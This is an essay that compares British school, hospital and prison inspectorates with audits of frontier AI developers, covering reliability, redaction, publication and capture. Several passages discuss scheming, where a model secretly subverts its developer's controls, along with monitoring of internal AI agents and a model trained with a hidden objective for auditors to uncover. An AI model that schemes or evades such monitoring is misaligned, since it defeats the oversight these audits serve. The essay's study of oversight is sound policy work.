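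These figures don't prove that anyone was biased. Ofsted tended to send permanent inspectors to schools with worse results or a previous "inadequate" grade, and it may have used information the researchers didn't have, such as complaints from parents. The gap remained sizeable after the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure. They think part of it is real, though probably smaller than 12 percentage points.

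Even half of that gap would matter to a head teacher whose job depended on the grade. In Schools Week's *Ofsted reform should focus on inspection reliability first*, Sims argues that perfect reliability isn't desirable, because human judgement is part of the point of a visit. But Sims thinks the lowest grades need good reliability because they can close a school or end a career.

### Agreement about hospitals

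*Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016) tested the CQC's hospital inspectors with ten short descriptions from earlier reports. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Can you rely on hospital ratings?* gives examples, such as a hospital where 40% of staff were behind with their mandatory training. The 286 people who completed the survey rated each description and said which of the five key questions it belonged to.

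They nearly all agreed on some descriptions, and 93% rated one of them "good". They split almost evenly on another, with 51% choosing "requires improvement" and 48% "good". The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for many raters. They also simulated teams of five by combining individual answers in a majority vote.

| | One inspector | Simulated team of five |
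|---|---|---|
| Which rating the evidence deserves | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Which key question it belongs to | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Inspectors were reasonably consistent about how good something was, but much less consistent about which category it belonged to, such as safety or responsiveness. One inspector gave the example of translation services. A lack of translators makes care less safe, but providing them also responds to patients' needs and makes assessments more effective. If inspectors can't reliably tell the categories apart, a patient should be careful about comparing two hospitals on "responsiveness" alone.

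Teams probably do better than individuals, but the table doesn't show what happens when people argue in a real meeting. Boyd and colleagues watched such meetings and saw some inspectors persuade each other, some become more divided and others hardly speak. Ten descriptions are also too few for precise figures. The 95% confidence interval for a team's agreement on ratings runs from 0.57 to 0.95.

A hospital inspection typically produced about 40 separate ratings. The CQC combined these into an overall rating using rules it didn't publish, according to *Wisdom of patients*, a study of patient feedback. If each of the 40 had a 95% chance of being right (an invented figure), two would be wrong on average. Boyd and colleagues suspected that changing one or two ratings could change the overall result, which would be unfair to a hospital on the borderline.

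### Who sits on the team

CQC teams in these inspections combined permanent inspectors with doctors, nurses and managers from other hospitals. They also included "experts by experience", people who have used health services or cared for someone who has. The prison inspectorate similarly brings education and pharmacy inspectors with it.

Professionals notice different things. One hospital consultant described an argument over a department with three "never events" in six months. These are serious mistakes, such as operating on the wrong part of the body, that hospitals should always be able to prevent. One inspector asked how anyone could call the department good. Another replied that its precautions against a repeat were the best he had ever seen. The consultant attributed the difference to seniority, since senior doctors know what happens to staff who do their best and then get a bad report.

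It isn't clear which of them was right, and a team with only one kind of expert might never have had the argument. Boyd and colleagues found that mixing professions had no substantial effect on how consistently teams rated the descriptions, but they suggest it may make ratings more accurate if team members listen to each other.

### What happened when the CQC lost its specialists

The CQC used to have separate inspection teams for hospitals, general practice and social care. In 2023 it merged them into mixed regional teams, and around the same time it introduced a single assessment framework for every service it covers, from dentists to hospital trusts. A review published by the CQC (2024) quotes its aims, which were reasonable. It wanted something simpler that reflected how different services deliver care across a local area and connected the registration of services with its judgements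 about their quality.

The results were bad enough for the government to ask Penny Dash, a doctor who chaired a regional NHS board, to review the commission. In 2024 she reported that it had lost a great deal of credibility with health and care providers, partly because it had lost expertise in their sectors. People told her of inspectors who had never been in a hospital before, and of one who inspected a care home but had never met a person with dementia. Providers also struggled to understand how the CQC reached its ratings, some of which drew on inspections several years old.

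*Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* found that the share of places the CQC had never rated rose from 13% to 19% between 2019 and 2024. The pandemic and the CQC's troubled new computer system probably contributed. Because so much changed at once, nobody can say how much damage the loss of specialists did by itself, but the computer system does not easily explain the stories about inspectors.

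*Reviews into CQC's operational effectiveness and single assessment framework*, a briefing from NHS Providers, which represents hospital trusts, lists rebuilding expertise among the CQC's next steps. In October 2025 the CQC proposed using separate frameworks for different sectors and ending the scoring system, which would undo much of the reform.

### Judging a developer by its own framework

Auditing a developer against its own safety framework, as Illinois will require from 2028, is like judging a prison by rules written by the person who runs it. This has some value because the company has to write its promises down, and an auditor can check whether staff ran a test on time and whether the right person approved it. But a cautious company with a demanding framework could get a worse report than a careless company with a vague one.

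Apollo Research proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended it to have. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

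- nothing in the model's training rewarded it for subverting its developer's controls;
- tough tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so;
- it never tried to while staff were using it inside the company;
- if it ever reasoned about doing so, somebody would notice.

Apollo Research is examining the same four areas in its pilot at OpenAI.

Like Expectations, these claims specify an outcome and let assessors choose how to find the evidence. They are easier to refute than to confirm. One genuine attempt at subversion in the company's logs would disprove the third claim, but even a million clean transcripts wouldn't prove it if the logs were incomplete.

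The second claim depends heavily on the tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on tests people built. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating each test as a scientific experiment and asking what it measured and which claims the result supports. For example, if a model refuses 100 requests for help with a weapon, the test shows that it refuses requests worded in those ways, but not that it lacks the knowledge or would refuse the same request in a different language.

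Claims also have to cover the right risks. Apollo's four claims leave out biological weapons because the organisation specialises in deception. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends starting with at least three areas: how the company monitors AI agents working inside it, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. If developers chose the claims themselves, they would be tempted to choose ones they knew they could defend.

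Even an excellent audit can address the wrong question if its scope is poorly chosen. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns about scope in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring, but the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

### An audit standards board

Human rights treaties gave prison inspectors a starting point that governments had already accepted. AI assessors have nothing comparable, so somebody has to write their standards. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a permanent board should write and revise them. It argues that publishing standards without such a board is actively harmful, because this produces many inconsistent documents that people ignore and that soon go out of date.

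Standards for AI are likely to age badly for several reasons. Developers keep changing their products. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and then the ability to handle and generate images. Larger models can develop abilities that nobody predicted. Other people find new uses for existing models. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for this, because nobody had foreseen it. Finally, a model that is harmless today may become dangerous when somebody releases a better tool for designing molecules.

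They also want auditors to examine how a company trains and manages its models, and whether its staff take safety seriously, because some problems can't be seen in the finished product. Drug regulators inspect factories for the same reason.

The case for a board is strong, though it rests mostly on comparisons with accounting, aviation, medicines and nuclear power, which had decades to learn from accidents. An AI board would have to write standards for accidents that haven't happened, and its best-informed members might well come from the companies that would have to meet them. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries have captured standard-setters before. Boards are also slow to agree. If one took 18 months to approve a test, developers might have replaced the model several times by then, so it would do better to publish short standards and revise them often.

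### Who could do the judging?

According to the summary of *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column republished by CPA Practice Advisor, the law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is only slightly exaggerated, because few people know both AI safety and formal auditing.

The CQC's experience suggests that an audit team should include both experienced auditors and AI specialists, and that giving auditors a few weeks of AI training won't be enough. A large accountancy firm could easily send generalists who know audit procedure but have never tried to make a model misbehave, much like the care-home inspector who had never met anyone with dementia. A specialist who has never run an audit may find a flaw but not ask who in the company was supposed to fix it.

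Different risks also need different specialists. Someone who can judge whether a model would help a person make a biological virus may know nothing about computer security. More than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking each developer to bring in several evaluation organisations with expertise in different risks. They also asked companies to let evaluators explain their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. This is a good idea even if it makes reports messier, because a single confident conclusion can hide an argument like the one the hospital inspectors had.

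### Six developers instead of thousands of schools

Ofsted completed 6,079 inspections of state schools in 2017–18, according to the National Audit Office's *Ofsted's inspection of schools*. An AI inspectorate that examined six frontier developers once a year would do about a thousandth as many.

With so few developers, it would be very hard to tell whether an assessor was too harsh. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between Ofsted's permanent and freelance inspectors, researchers would need about 250 inspections by each group. At six inspections a year in total, that would take more than 80 years. A paired study would be quicker but wouldn't prove much. Even if two teams visited all six developers and agreed every time, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 54%.

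An AI inspectorate would also have less basis for judging what is normal. Prison inspectors can compare a prison's survey results with those from similar prisons. An AI assessor who learns that a developer reads one in 1,000 of its internal transcripts may have only five competitors to compare it with, all of which have copied each other. Boyd and colleagues found that hospital inspectors, who lacked clear criteria, tended to judge a hospital against others they knew. An AI assessor who did the same might call a dangerous practice acceptable because all six companies did it.

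AI assessors can make up for some of this. They can compare a developer with its own past and with other kinds of organization, for example by judging its computer security against a bank's. They can also measure how far two teams of assessors agree about a single company by giving both teams the same 500 transcripts and safety claims. This would be a larger version of the experiment with ten hospital descriptions.

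Assessors can also test validity in a way that school inspectors can't, because a developer can build a model with a secret flaw and see who finds it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it, and three found the objective. An audit standards board could require assessors to pass tests like this before examining a developer.

### Fixed standards or expert judgement?

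Fixed standards let a developer know in advance what it has to do, and let the public see whether it did. Less experienced assessors can apply them, which helps when experts are scarce, and they make it harder for a company to sway an assessor. The usual objection is that companies learn to pass the test. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) concedes that a list of yes-or-no questions would make its inspectors more consistent, but argues that most people wouldn't want them to judge education by the equivalent of a multiple-choice test.

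More detailed standards don't always produce more agreement. Boyd and colleagues cite research in which Australian nursing-home inspectors, who had a few broad standards, agreed with each other more than American inspectors, who had many detailed ones. One likely reason is that an inspector can keep a short list in mind throughout a visit and notice when evidence is missing. Dutch nursing-home inspectors using a highly structured form still interpreted its criteria very differently.

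Expert judgement suits AI because assessors will keep meeting things that no rule covers. The drawback is that a developer with a bad report can always say that a different expert would have disagreed, and evidence from schools and hospitals suggests that this would sometimes be true.

The best arrangement for AI is probably close to the prison inspectorate's. A board would set a short list of outcomes, such as Apollo's four claims and their equivalents for other risks, and assessors would decide how to test them. The board could set detailed rules for the few things that won't go out of date quickly, such as how long a company must keep its logs. Assessors should write down their reasons fully enough for a second team to check them.

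How much judgement assessors should be allowed also depends on the consequences of their decisions. Sims's argument about the lowest school grades applies here too. A disputed judgement will cause an argument if the assessor can only publish an opinion. But if it could block the release of a model worth billions of dollars, the developer would challenge it in court, and a judge would want to see a rule that the developer could have read beforehand.

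## Who decides what is published?

Most British inspectorates decide for themselves how much of their judgements to publish, and when. The Home Secretary decides when to publish the borders inspector's reports, and the international committees that visit prisons need the consent of the government they have criticised before they can publish. Evaluators inside AI companies can usually publish their conclusions, but the companies can remove much of the evidence.

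### From draft to publication

Managers normally hear the main findings long before the public does. The five home affairs and justice inspectorates that the National Audit Office studied briefed senior staff at the end of the visit or two weeks later. Inspectors then finish a draft and let the inspected body check the facts. The CQC gives hospitals ten working days for this, and Ofsted gives schools five.

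The inspected body may correct errors but has no right to change a judgement. The two are hard to separate because a judgement may depend on the facts being corrected. Suppose a draft says that nurses missed 12 safety checks out of 40, and the hospital shows that they recorded six of those 12 on a different computer system. The inspectors have to change the number and may have to reconsider a rating based on it. A manager who dislikes a rating therefore has a reason to dispute the numbers, and the inspectors have to tell honest corrections from lobbying. Keeping a record of each change and the reason for it helps.

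In 2013–14, inspection reports came out two to eight months after the fieldwork ended. The prison inspectorate's present deadline of 14 weeks is near the quick end of that range. Some of the reports came from joint inspections, which probably take longer because several inspectorates have to agree on one text. Managers know what the inspectors found before publication, but prisoners' families and the public have to wait for the report, and by then the prison may have improved or got worse.

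### The borders inspector

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examines passport control, visas, asylum decisions and immigration enforcement. The Home Office carries out most of these functions and also publishes the inspector's reports. It began publishing them in January 2014, after legal advice that the UK Borders Act 2007, which created the inspector's post, required the Home Secretary to do so. The other inspectorates in the National Audit Office's study published their own reports.

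In 2014 the Home Secretary took between 43 and 163 days to publish a report after the chief inspector handed it over. Both sides had already agreed the facts by then, so the delay wasn't for correcting mistakes. The longest delay exceeded the time the prison inspectorate now allows for the whole process. The chief inspector thought the delays made inspection less effective and contributed to a sense that he was losing his independence.

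The Home Secretary could also remove material on national security grounds, and had done so four times. Police inspectors have to leave out material for similar reasons, but under the Police Act 1996 they decide what to leave out. Few people would want an inspector to publish the weak points in airport security, so the important difference is who makes that decision.

The Home Office later promised to publish the reports within eight weeks, but often missed that deadline. By February 2024 more than a dozen were waiting to be published, and the chief inspector, David Neal, had complained publicly about the backlog. That month the *Daily Mail* published his claim that border officers had failed to check many high-risk private flights at London City Airport. The Home Office dismissed him on 20 February, about a month before his term was due to end. It said he had broken the terms of his appointment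 and lost the Home Secretary's confidence. Ministers called his figures misleading, while Neal said he had been dismissed for doing his job.

Nine days later, the Home Office published 13 of his reports at once. On the same day, an official inquiry reported on the police officer who had murdered Sarah Everard, a case that was bound to fill the news. Whether or not anyone planned the timing, it shows that a department can keep a report's readership small by publishing it on a busy news day, without redacting anything.

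People can reasonably disagree about whether Neal should have gone to a newspaper, but an inspector who can't publish has to choose between waiting and leaking. A prison inspector with the same concern could have published it in a report. An AI evaluator whose contract lets the company choose the publication date would face the same choice as Neal.

### Confidential reports to governments

The treaty bodies deliberately accept much more secrecy than the borders inspector. The European committee, the CPT, sends its report to the government in confidence and publishes it only when the government asks, together with the government's comments. The UN subcommittee does the same under article 16 of OPCAT. Most European governments agree to publication, and several have agreed in advance for every report, but Russia kept most of the reports on it secret.

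If a government publishes part of a report, the subcommittee may publish the rest. This protects against selective quotation, such as a minister releasing a paragraph that praises a new prison kitchen but withholding the pages about beatings.

If a government refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the CPT can make a public statement. The government first gets a chance to give its views, and two-thirds of the committee's members have to vote in favour. The CPT made 11 such statements between 1992 and 2024, about six countries. Its first described torture by the Turkish police as widespread, and it had to make a second one about Turkey four years later. Four of the 11 concerned Russia, chiefly over Chechnya. These repeated statements suggest that the sanction doesn't work very well.

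A public statement may have had more effect in Belgium. In 2017 the CPT issued one about what happened to prisoners when prison staff went on strike, and in 2019 Belgium passed a law guaranteeing a minimum service during strikes. Others had also asked for the law, but Belgium had a reputation it wanted to keep.

The UN subcommittee can't make such a statement by itself. It has to ask a separate body, the UN Committee against Torture, which can make a public statement or publish the confidential report.

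The committees keep their findings secret in exchange for access to places that governments would otherwise close to them. A government that expected every finding to be published might never have signed the treaty, or might show visitors as little as possible. Confidentiality also gives officials time to move a prisoner or suspend a violent officer before they have to defend themselves in public.

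The drawback is that governments with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse publication. A prisoner's family in a country that publishes nothing may never learn that inspectors found torture in the local police station. A confidential scheme for auditing AI developers should therefore have a rule for ending the confidentiality, and someone other than the company should apply it.

### One word or a report card

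A report published promptly and in full can still do harm because of how inspectors sum up their findings. In November 2022 Ofsted inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading, which it had rated "outstanding" in 2009. The inspectors graded teaching and pupils' behaviour "good". But they found weaknesses in how the school protected children, including in staff training and record-keeping, and graded its leadership "inadequate". That made the overall grade "inadequate" too, the same grade Ofsted would have given a school that was failing at everything.

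The head teacher, Ruth Perry, knew the result long before the report came out, and confidentiality rules limited whom she could tell. She took her own life in January 2023. Ofsted published the report in March, and when inspectors returned in June they graded the school "good".

In December 2023 the senior coroner for Berkshire, Heidi Connor, concluded that the inspection had contributed to Perry's suicide and that parts of it had lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity. In a further report on preventing future deaths, she criticised a system that could give the same one-word grade to a dreadful school and to a good one with problems it could fix before publication. She also raised concerns about the confidentiality rules and how long Ofsted took to publish.

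The government ended overall grades for state schools in September 2024. Since November 2025, Ofsted has published report cards on which inspectors grade areas such as achievement, inclusion, and attendance and behaviour, each on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Inspectors record separately whether the school meets the standards for keeping children safe. A school like Caversham would still get a bad mark, but parents could see its decent marks too.

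An independent review that Ofsted commissioned concluded that its new report cards didn't reduce the pressure on head teachers to get a good result. Parents also lose a simple overall grade, and some will make their own by counting the good marks. Still, a report card is fairer than a one-word grade, and it tells a head teacher what to fix.

An overall grade for an AI developer would be at least as misleading. A company might have excellent safeguards against biological weapons and poor control over the AI agents that write its own code. An average of the two would not help anyone worried about either. An overall grade could also move the share price of a listed company, which would give its executives a strong reason to fight over one word in the draft. A separate grade for each risk, with the reasons next to it, would be better, but the assessor has to be able to publish those reasons.

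### What METR could publish about Anthropic

In November 2026, the evaluator METR had to publish some of its conclusions without the main evidence for them. It had investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing research on AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviews with employees.

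Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they put AI's share at roughly 80%, but said an overall rate of 1.3 or three times the old one wouldn't have surprised them.

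Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

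Readers can still check part of the argument. METR analysed an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, and in the main analysis the index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. But Brinsa points out that other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR settled on about two partly because of evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

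*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so one of METR's most alarming conclusions is also one of the hardest to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

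Anthropic said the redactions covered confidential material that might help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, made a similar argument but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

The argument for redacting methods that would speed up AI development is partly about safety. If development is already dangerously fast, as Anthropic's chief executive says it is, those methods shouldn't be published. But redacting them also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. An outsider can't tell which reason decided a particular case, and in many cases both probably apply.

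The result also fell short of what Anthropic had described three weeks earlier, in October, when it said its evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public. In November, the public received the conclusions but less than half of the best evidence.

### More access, more redaction

Anthropic had more power over the text of an earlier METR review but used it less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. The company redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented, much as inspectors do after a fact check, but changed none of their conclusions.

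This is probably because they had seen much less. They worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. The team behind the November assessment saw training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, which would be valuable to a competitor. If so, deeper access will usually lead to heavier redaction, and the number of redactions in a report is a poor guide to how open a company has been. A reader who used it to compare two developers could easily prefer the one that had shown its evaluators nothing sensitive.

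METR's access also let it see an estimate that was missing from the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

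The public statement wasn't false, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out a doubt the company had recorded internally. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR disclose this. It also let METR disagree with it about a safety threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

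None of this tested Anthropic's tolerance very hard. The company broadly agreed with METR's main conclusion, which supported the call by Anthropic's chief executive for the industry to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may like a company whose research is going twice as fast. Nobody knows yet what Anthropic would redact if METR found that Anthropic staff had ignored a dangerous result.

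METR published a week after its access to the data ended, on 29 October, whereas the British inspectorates took at least two months. But its doubts about the July models became public nearly four months after the date they referred to. Assessors who write faster than inspectors can still be late if they have to wait for the company's own report and that report covers models the company has already replaced.

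### OpenAI's rule on what staff say

The evaluators at OpenAI have similar rights. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on what the models' training rewarded and the other on testing, internal deployment and whether anyone could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, a restriction that prison inspectors would find strange. It may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

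Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells Apollo that the company's system for monitoring its AI agents was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo has the system's logs and they show a gap, it can report the gap. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI may refuse because the engineer was wrong, because it doesn't know, or because the account is embarrassing. Readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, but they might not learn what it was.

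OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting a rule like this, since engineers can misremember and a remark over lunch isn't the company's official position. Prison inspectors also look for other kinds of evidence to support what they hear, but they decide for themselves when the support is good enough. In a normal fact check, a sentence stays in unless the inspected body shows that it is wrong, whereas under the attestation rule OpenAI can get a sentence removed by doing nothing.

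The rule works worst for things only staff know, such as whether a manager pressed them to finish a safety test early. There may be no log of that, and the company is unlikely to attest to it. Apollo could reduce the problem by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI refused and the general subject of each. Matching accounts from several employees currently count for no more than one account. If OpenAI agreed to change the rule, Apollo could also say that several employees had independently told it the same thing.

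OpenAI also has rules on "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, this phrase means that someone who finds a flaw waits before publishing it so that the company can repair it first. Waiting makes sense when criminals could use the flaw, but less so when the finding is that the company broke its own rules, since nobody could exploit that. An agreement should therefore set a fixed end to the period, or the evaluators may wait as long as the borders inspector did.

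Apollo Research calls its right to explain these conditions "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. This right is a safeguard because readers who know that evidence is missing can trust the conclusion a little less, though they still don't know whether the evidence would have changed it.

### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's assessment and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. She repeated that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and wrote: "This is a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

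Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with each other before public safety.

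Byrne is right about the logic, because White's reason applies to publication, and a committee that kept the text secret wouldn't accelerate anyone. Anthropic may worry, without saying so, that the committee wouldn't keep it secret. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents from an American businessman who was visiting London, and published them although a Californian court had sealed them. Many people thought this was in the public interest, but a company's lawyer would still remember it.

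The committee can't easily force anyone to hand over the documents. British select committees can order people to produce documents, but the House of Commons hasn't fined anyone since 1666, and these documents are presumably in California. The US Congress is in a much stronger position. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read everything.

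### Would a public reader be enough?

If MPs or officials read the full text, they could judge quite well whether Anthropic had removed trade secrets or embarrassing material. They would only need to compare the two versions and ask why each passage was removed. METR's discovery about the two versions of the Risk Report shows how much a reader can learn this way.

MPs would find it harder to judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. A committee with a few clerks won't resolve that uncertainty. The British government's AI Security Institute could make a serious attempt, and White describes Anthropic's work with it warmly. But the institute needs developers' goodwill to test their models, so it might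 hesitate to accuse one of hiding something.

Britain has an official who does a similar job for government documents. When a public body refuses a freedom of information request, the Information Commissioner can read the withheld text, decide whether the body was entitled to withhold it, and order its release if not. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. The commissioner doesn't need to be an expert in every subject, because the question is whether a legal exemption applies. A reader with the same power over AI assessments could let Anthropic remove a training metric but make it restore a paragraph about a missed safety check.

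Without that power, a public reader may be no better placed than the borders inspector. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reads secret material, but the prime minister can have passages removed from its reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He didn't clear it until after the general election that December, and it wasn't published until the following July.

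Even a powerful official can certify that METR described the evidence honestly, but other researchers need to see the evidence to find a mistake that METR and the official both missed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. She writes that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is very young, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. She wrote some weeks before METR's assessment came out, but her argument applies to it rather well.

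Anthropic's objection is weaker against delayed publication than against immediate publication. A training metric from October 2026 could help a competitor that winter but be nearly useless two years later, once methods have changed. A law could therefore require the full report to go to a public body immediately and to be published after, say, 18 months, except for any passage the company persuaded that body was still dangerous. By then the evidence would be too old to show whether current models were safe, but researchers could use it to assess METR's past judgement and decide how far to trust its next report.

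Illinois has chosen almost the opposite approach. The developer will redact its own audit report and may never have to show the state the full version. A company with good reasons for its redactions would lose little if it had to explain them to an official who had read the full report.

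## What keeps inspectors independent?

An inspector with full access and the right to publish may still go easy on the people being inspected. The inspector may hope to work for them one day, share their view of the job, or need their help with the next report. British inspectorates are reasonably independent of the prisons, schools and police forces they visit, but less independent of ministers, who choose the chief inspectors and set their budgets. Most AI assessors don't depend on a minister, but the developer they assess usually picks them and sometimes pays them.

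### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. A rule can cost or save an industry a great deal, but it usually makes little difference to any one customer, so the industry works much harder to influence it. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, people already in an occupation may support licensing because it keeps competitors out.

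Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). The industry must, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. An inspector may be lenient for other reasons, such as a lack of evidence, or because leniency is right. Critics who allege capture therefore have to say what the public interest required, show that decisions moved away from it, and show that the industry caused the move. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which leaves regulation less useful but still worth having.

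Stigler wrote mainly about who gets the rules they want. The concern with inspectors is their judgement, which can be influenced by money, appointments, career prospects, a shared outlook or control of information. Each of these needs its own remedy. A ban on owning shares, for instance, doesn't stop an inspector from favouring a company they hope to work for.

Pressure from ministers can resemble capture by an industry, because the Justice Secretary is responsible for the prisons. When the same minister chooses the chief inspector of prisons, the inspected body is in effect choosing its inspector.

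### Ministers and chief inspectors

The National Audit Office found in 2015 that ministers effectively decided who became a chief inspector, how long the term lasted and how much money the inspectorate got. Committees of MPs usually questioned the candidate first, but ministers could ignore their advice. First terms ran from three to five years. The borders inspector got three years, then two extensions of two years each, so the Home Secretary had two chances to let him go. The Home Office's director general for international and immigration policy, whose field he inspected, appraised him every year.

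The National Audit Office found that inspectors carried out their inspections independently, whoever had set the programme, and it didn't accuse ministers of using these powers to punish anyone. But it warned that a short term in office could make it harder for a new chief inspector to establish their independence.

Nick Hardwick became chief inspector of prisons in 2010 and later reported rising violence in understaffed prisons. In late 2014 the Justice Secretary, Chris Grayling, told him that he would have to reapply to stay beyond his five-year term. Hardwick declined because he didn't think he could be independent of a minister he was asking for a job. Grayling was entitled to hold an open competition, which is a normal way to fill a public post. But whatever his motive, later chief inspectors could see that a minister they criticised might decide whether they got another term. The Home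 Office dismissed David Neal, the borders inspector, in 2024, before his term ended.

A single long term would remove most of this pressure. The head of the National Audit Office serves for ten years, cannot be reappointed, and can be removed only if both Houses of Parliament ask for it. In November 2014 a committee of MPs recommended that the prison inspectorate also become more independent of government and report to Parliament. Ministers still decide whether to reappoint the chief inspector, as they did with Charlie Taylor's second term.

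A government AI inspectorate would need the same protection. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to encourage the use of AI in Britain. If the institute embarrassed a developer, it could cause trouble for colleagues seeking that developer's investment. The National Audit Office criticised a similar arrangement at the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, where the officials who looked after the inspectorates worked in the directorates responsible for the inspected services.

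### Police officers inspecting the police

Until 2012 every chief inspector of constabulary had been a police officer, and former chief constables usually filled the other senior posts. They knew a great deal about policing, but they were judging old colleagues and methods they had used themselves. Tom Winsor, who took over in October 2012, was a lawyer and former rail regulator. In 2014 his inspectors found that forces were failing to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them. A former chief constable might have published the same finding, so this doesn't prove that an outsider was tougher.

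Winsor's independence had limits too. He had just written a review of police pay that many officers resented. Theresa May, the Home Secretary, had commissioned the review and then chose him as chief inspector, so his independence from the police was clearer than his independence from the government. Andy Cooke, who succeeded him in 2022, and Michelle Skeer, now the interim head, had both been chief constables.

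Some evidence on whether an inspector's past matters comes from Australian nursing homes. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied the attitudes of nursing-home inspectors and found three distinct forms of capture:

- identifying with the industry;
- sympathising with the problems that homes face in meeting the standards;
- not being tough about enforcement.

Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. But a past job in the industry didn't predict whether inspectors identified or sympathised with the homes. Those who did tended to be hoping for a job in the industry later.

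Makkai and Braithwaite measured attitudes, so their results don't show how many bad homes escaped criticism. But the results do suggest that checking only where inspectors used to work isn't enough. The police inspectorate, for example, borrows serving officers who will go back to their forces, and many of Ofsted's freelance inspectors have worked in schools at the same time.

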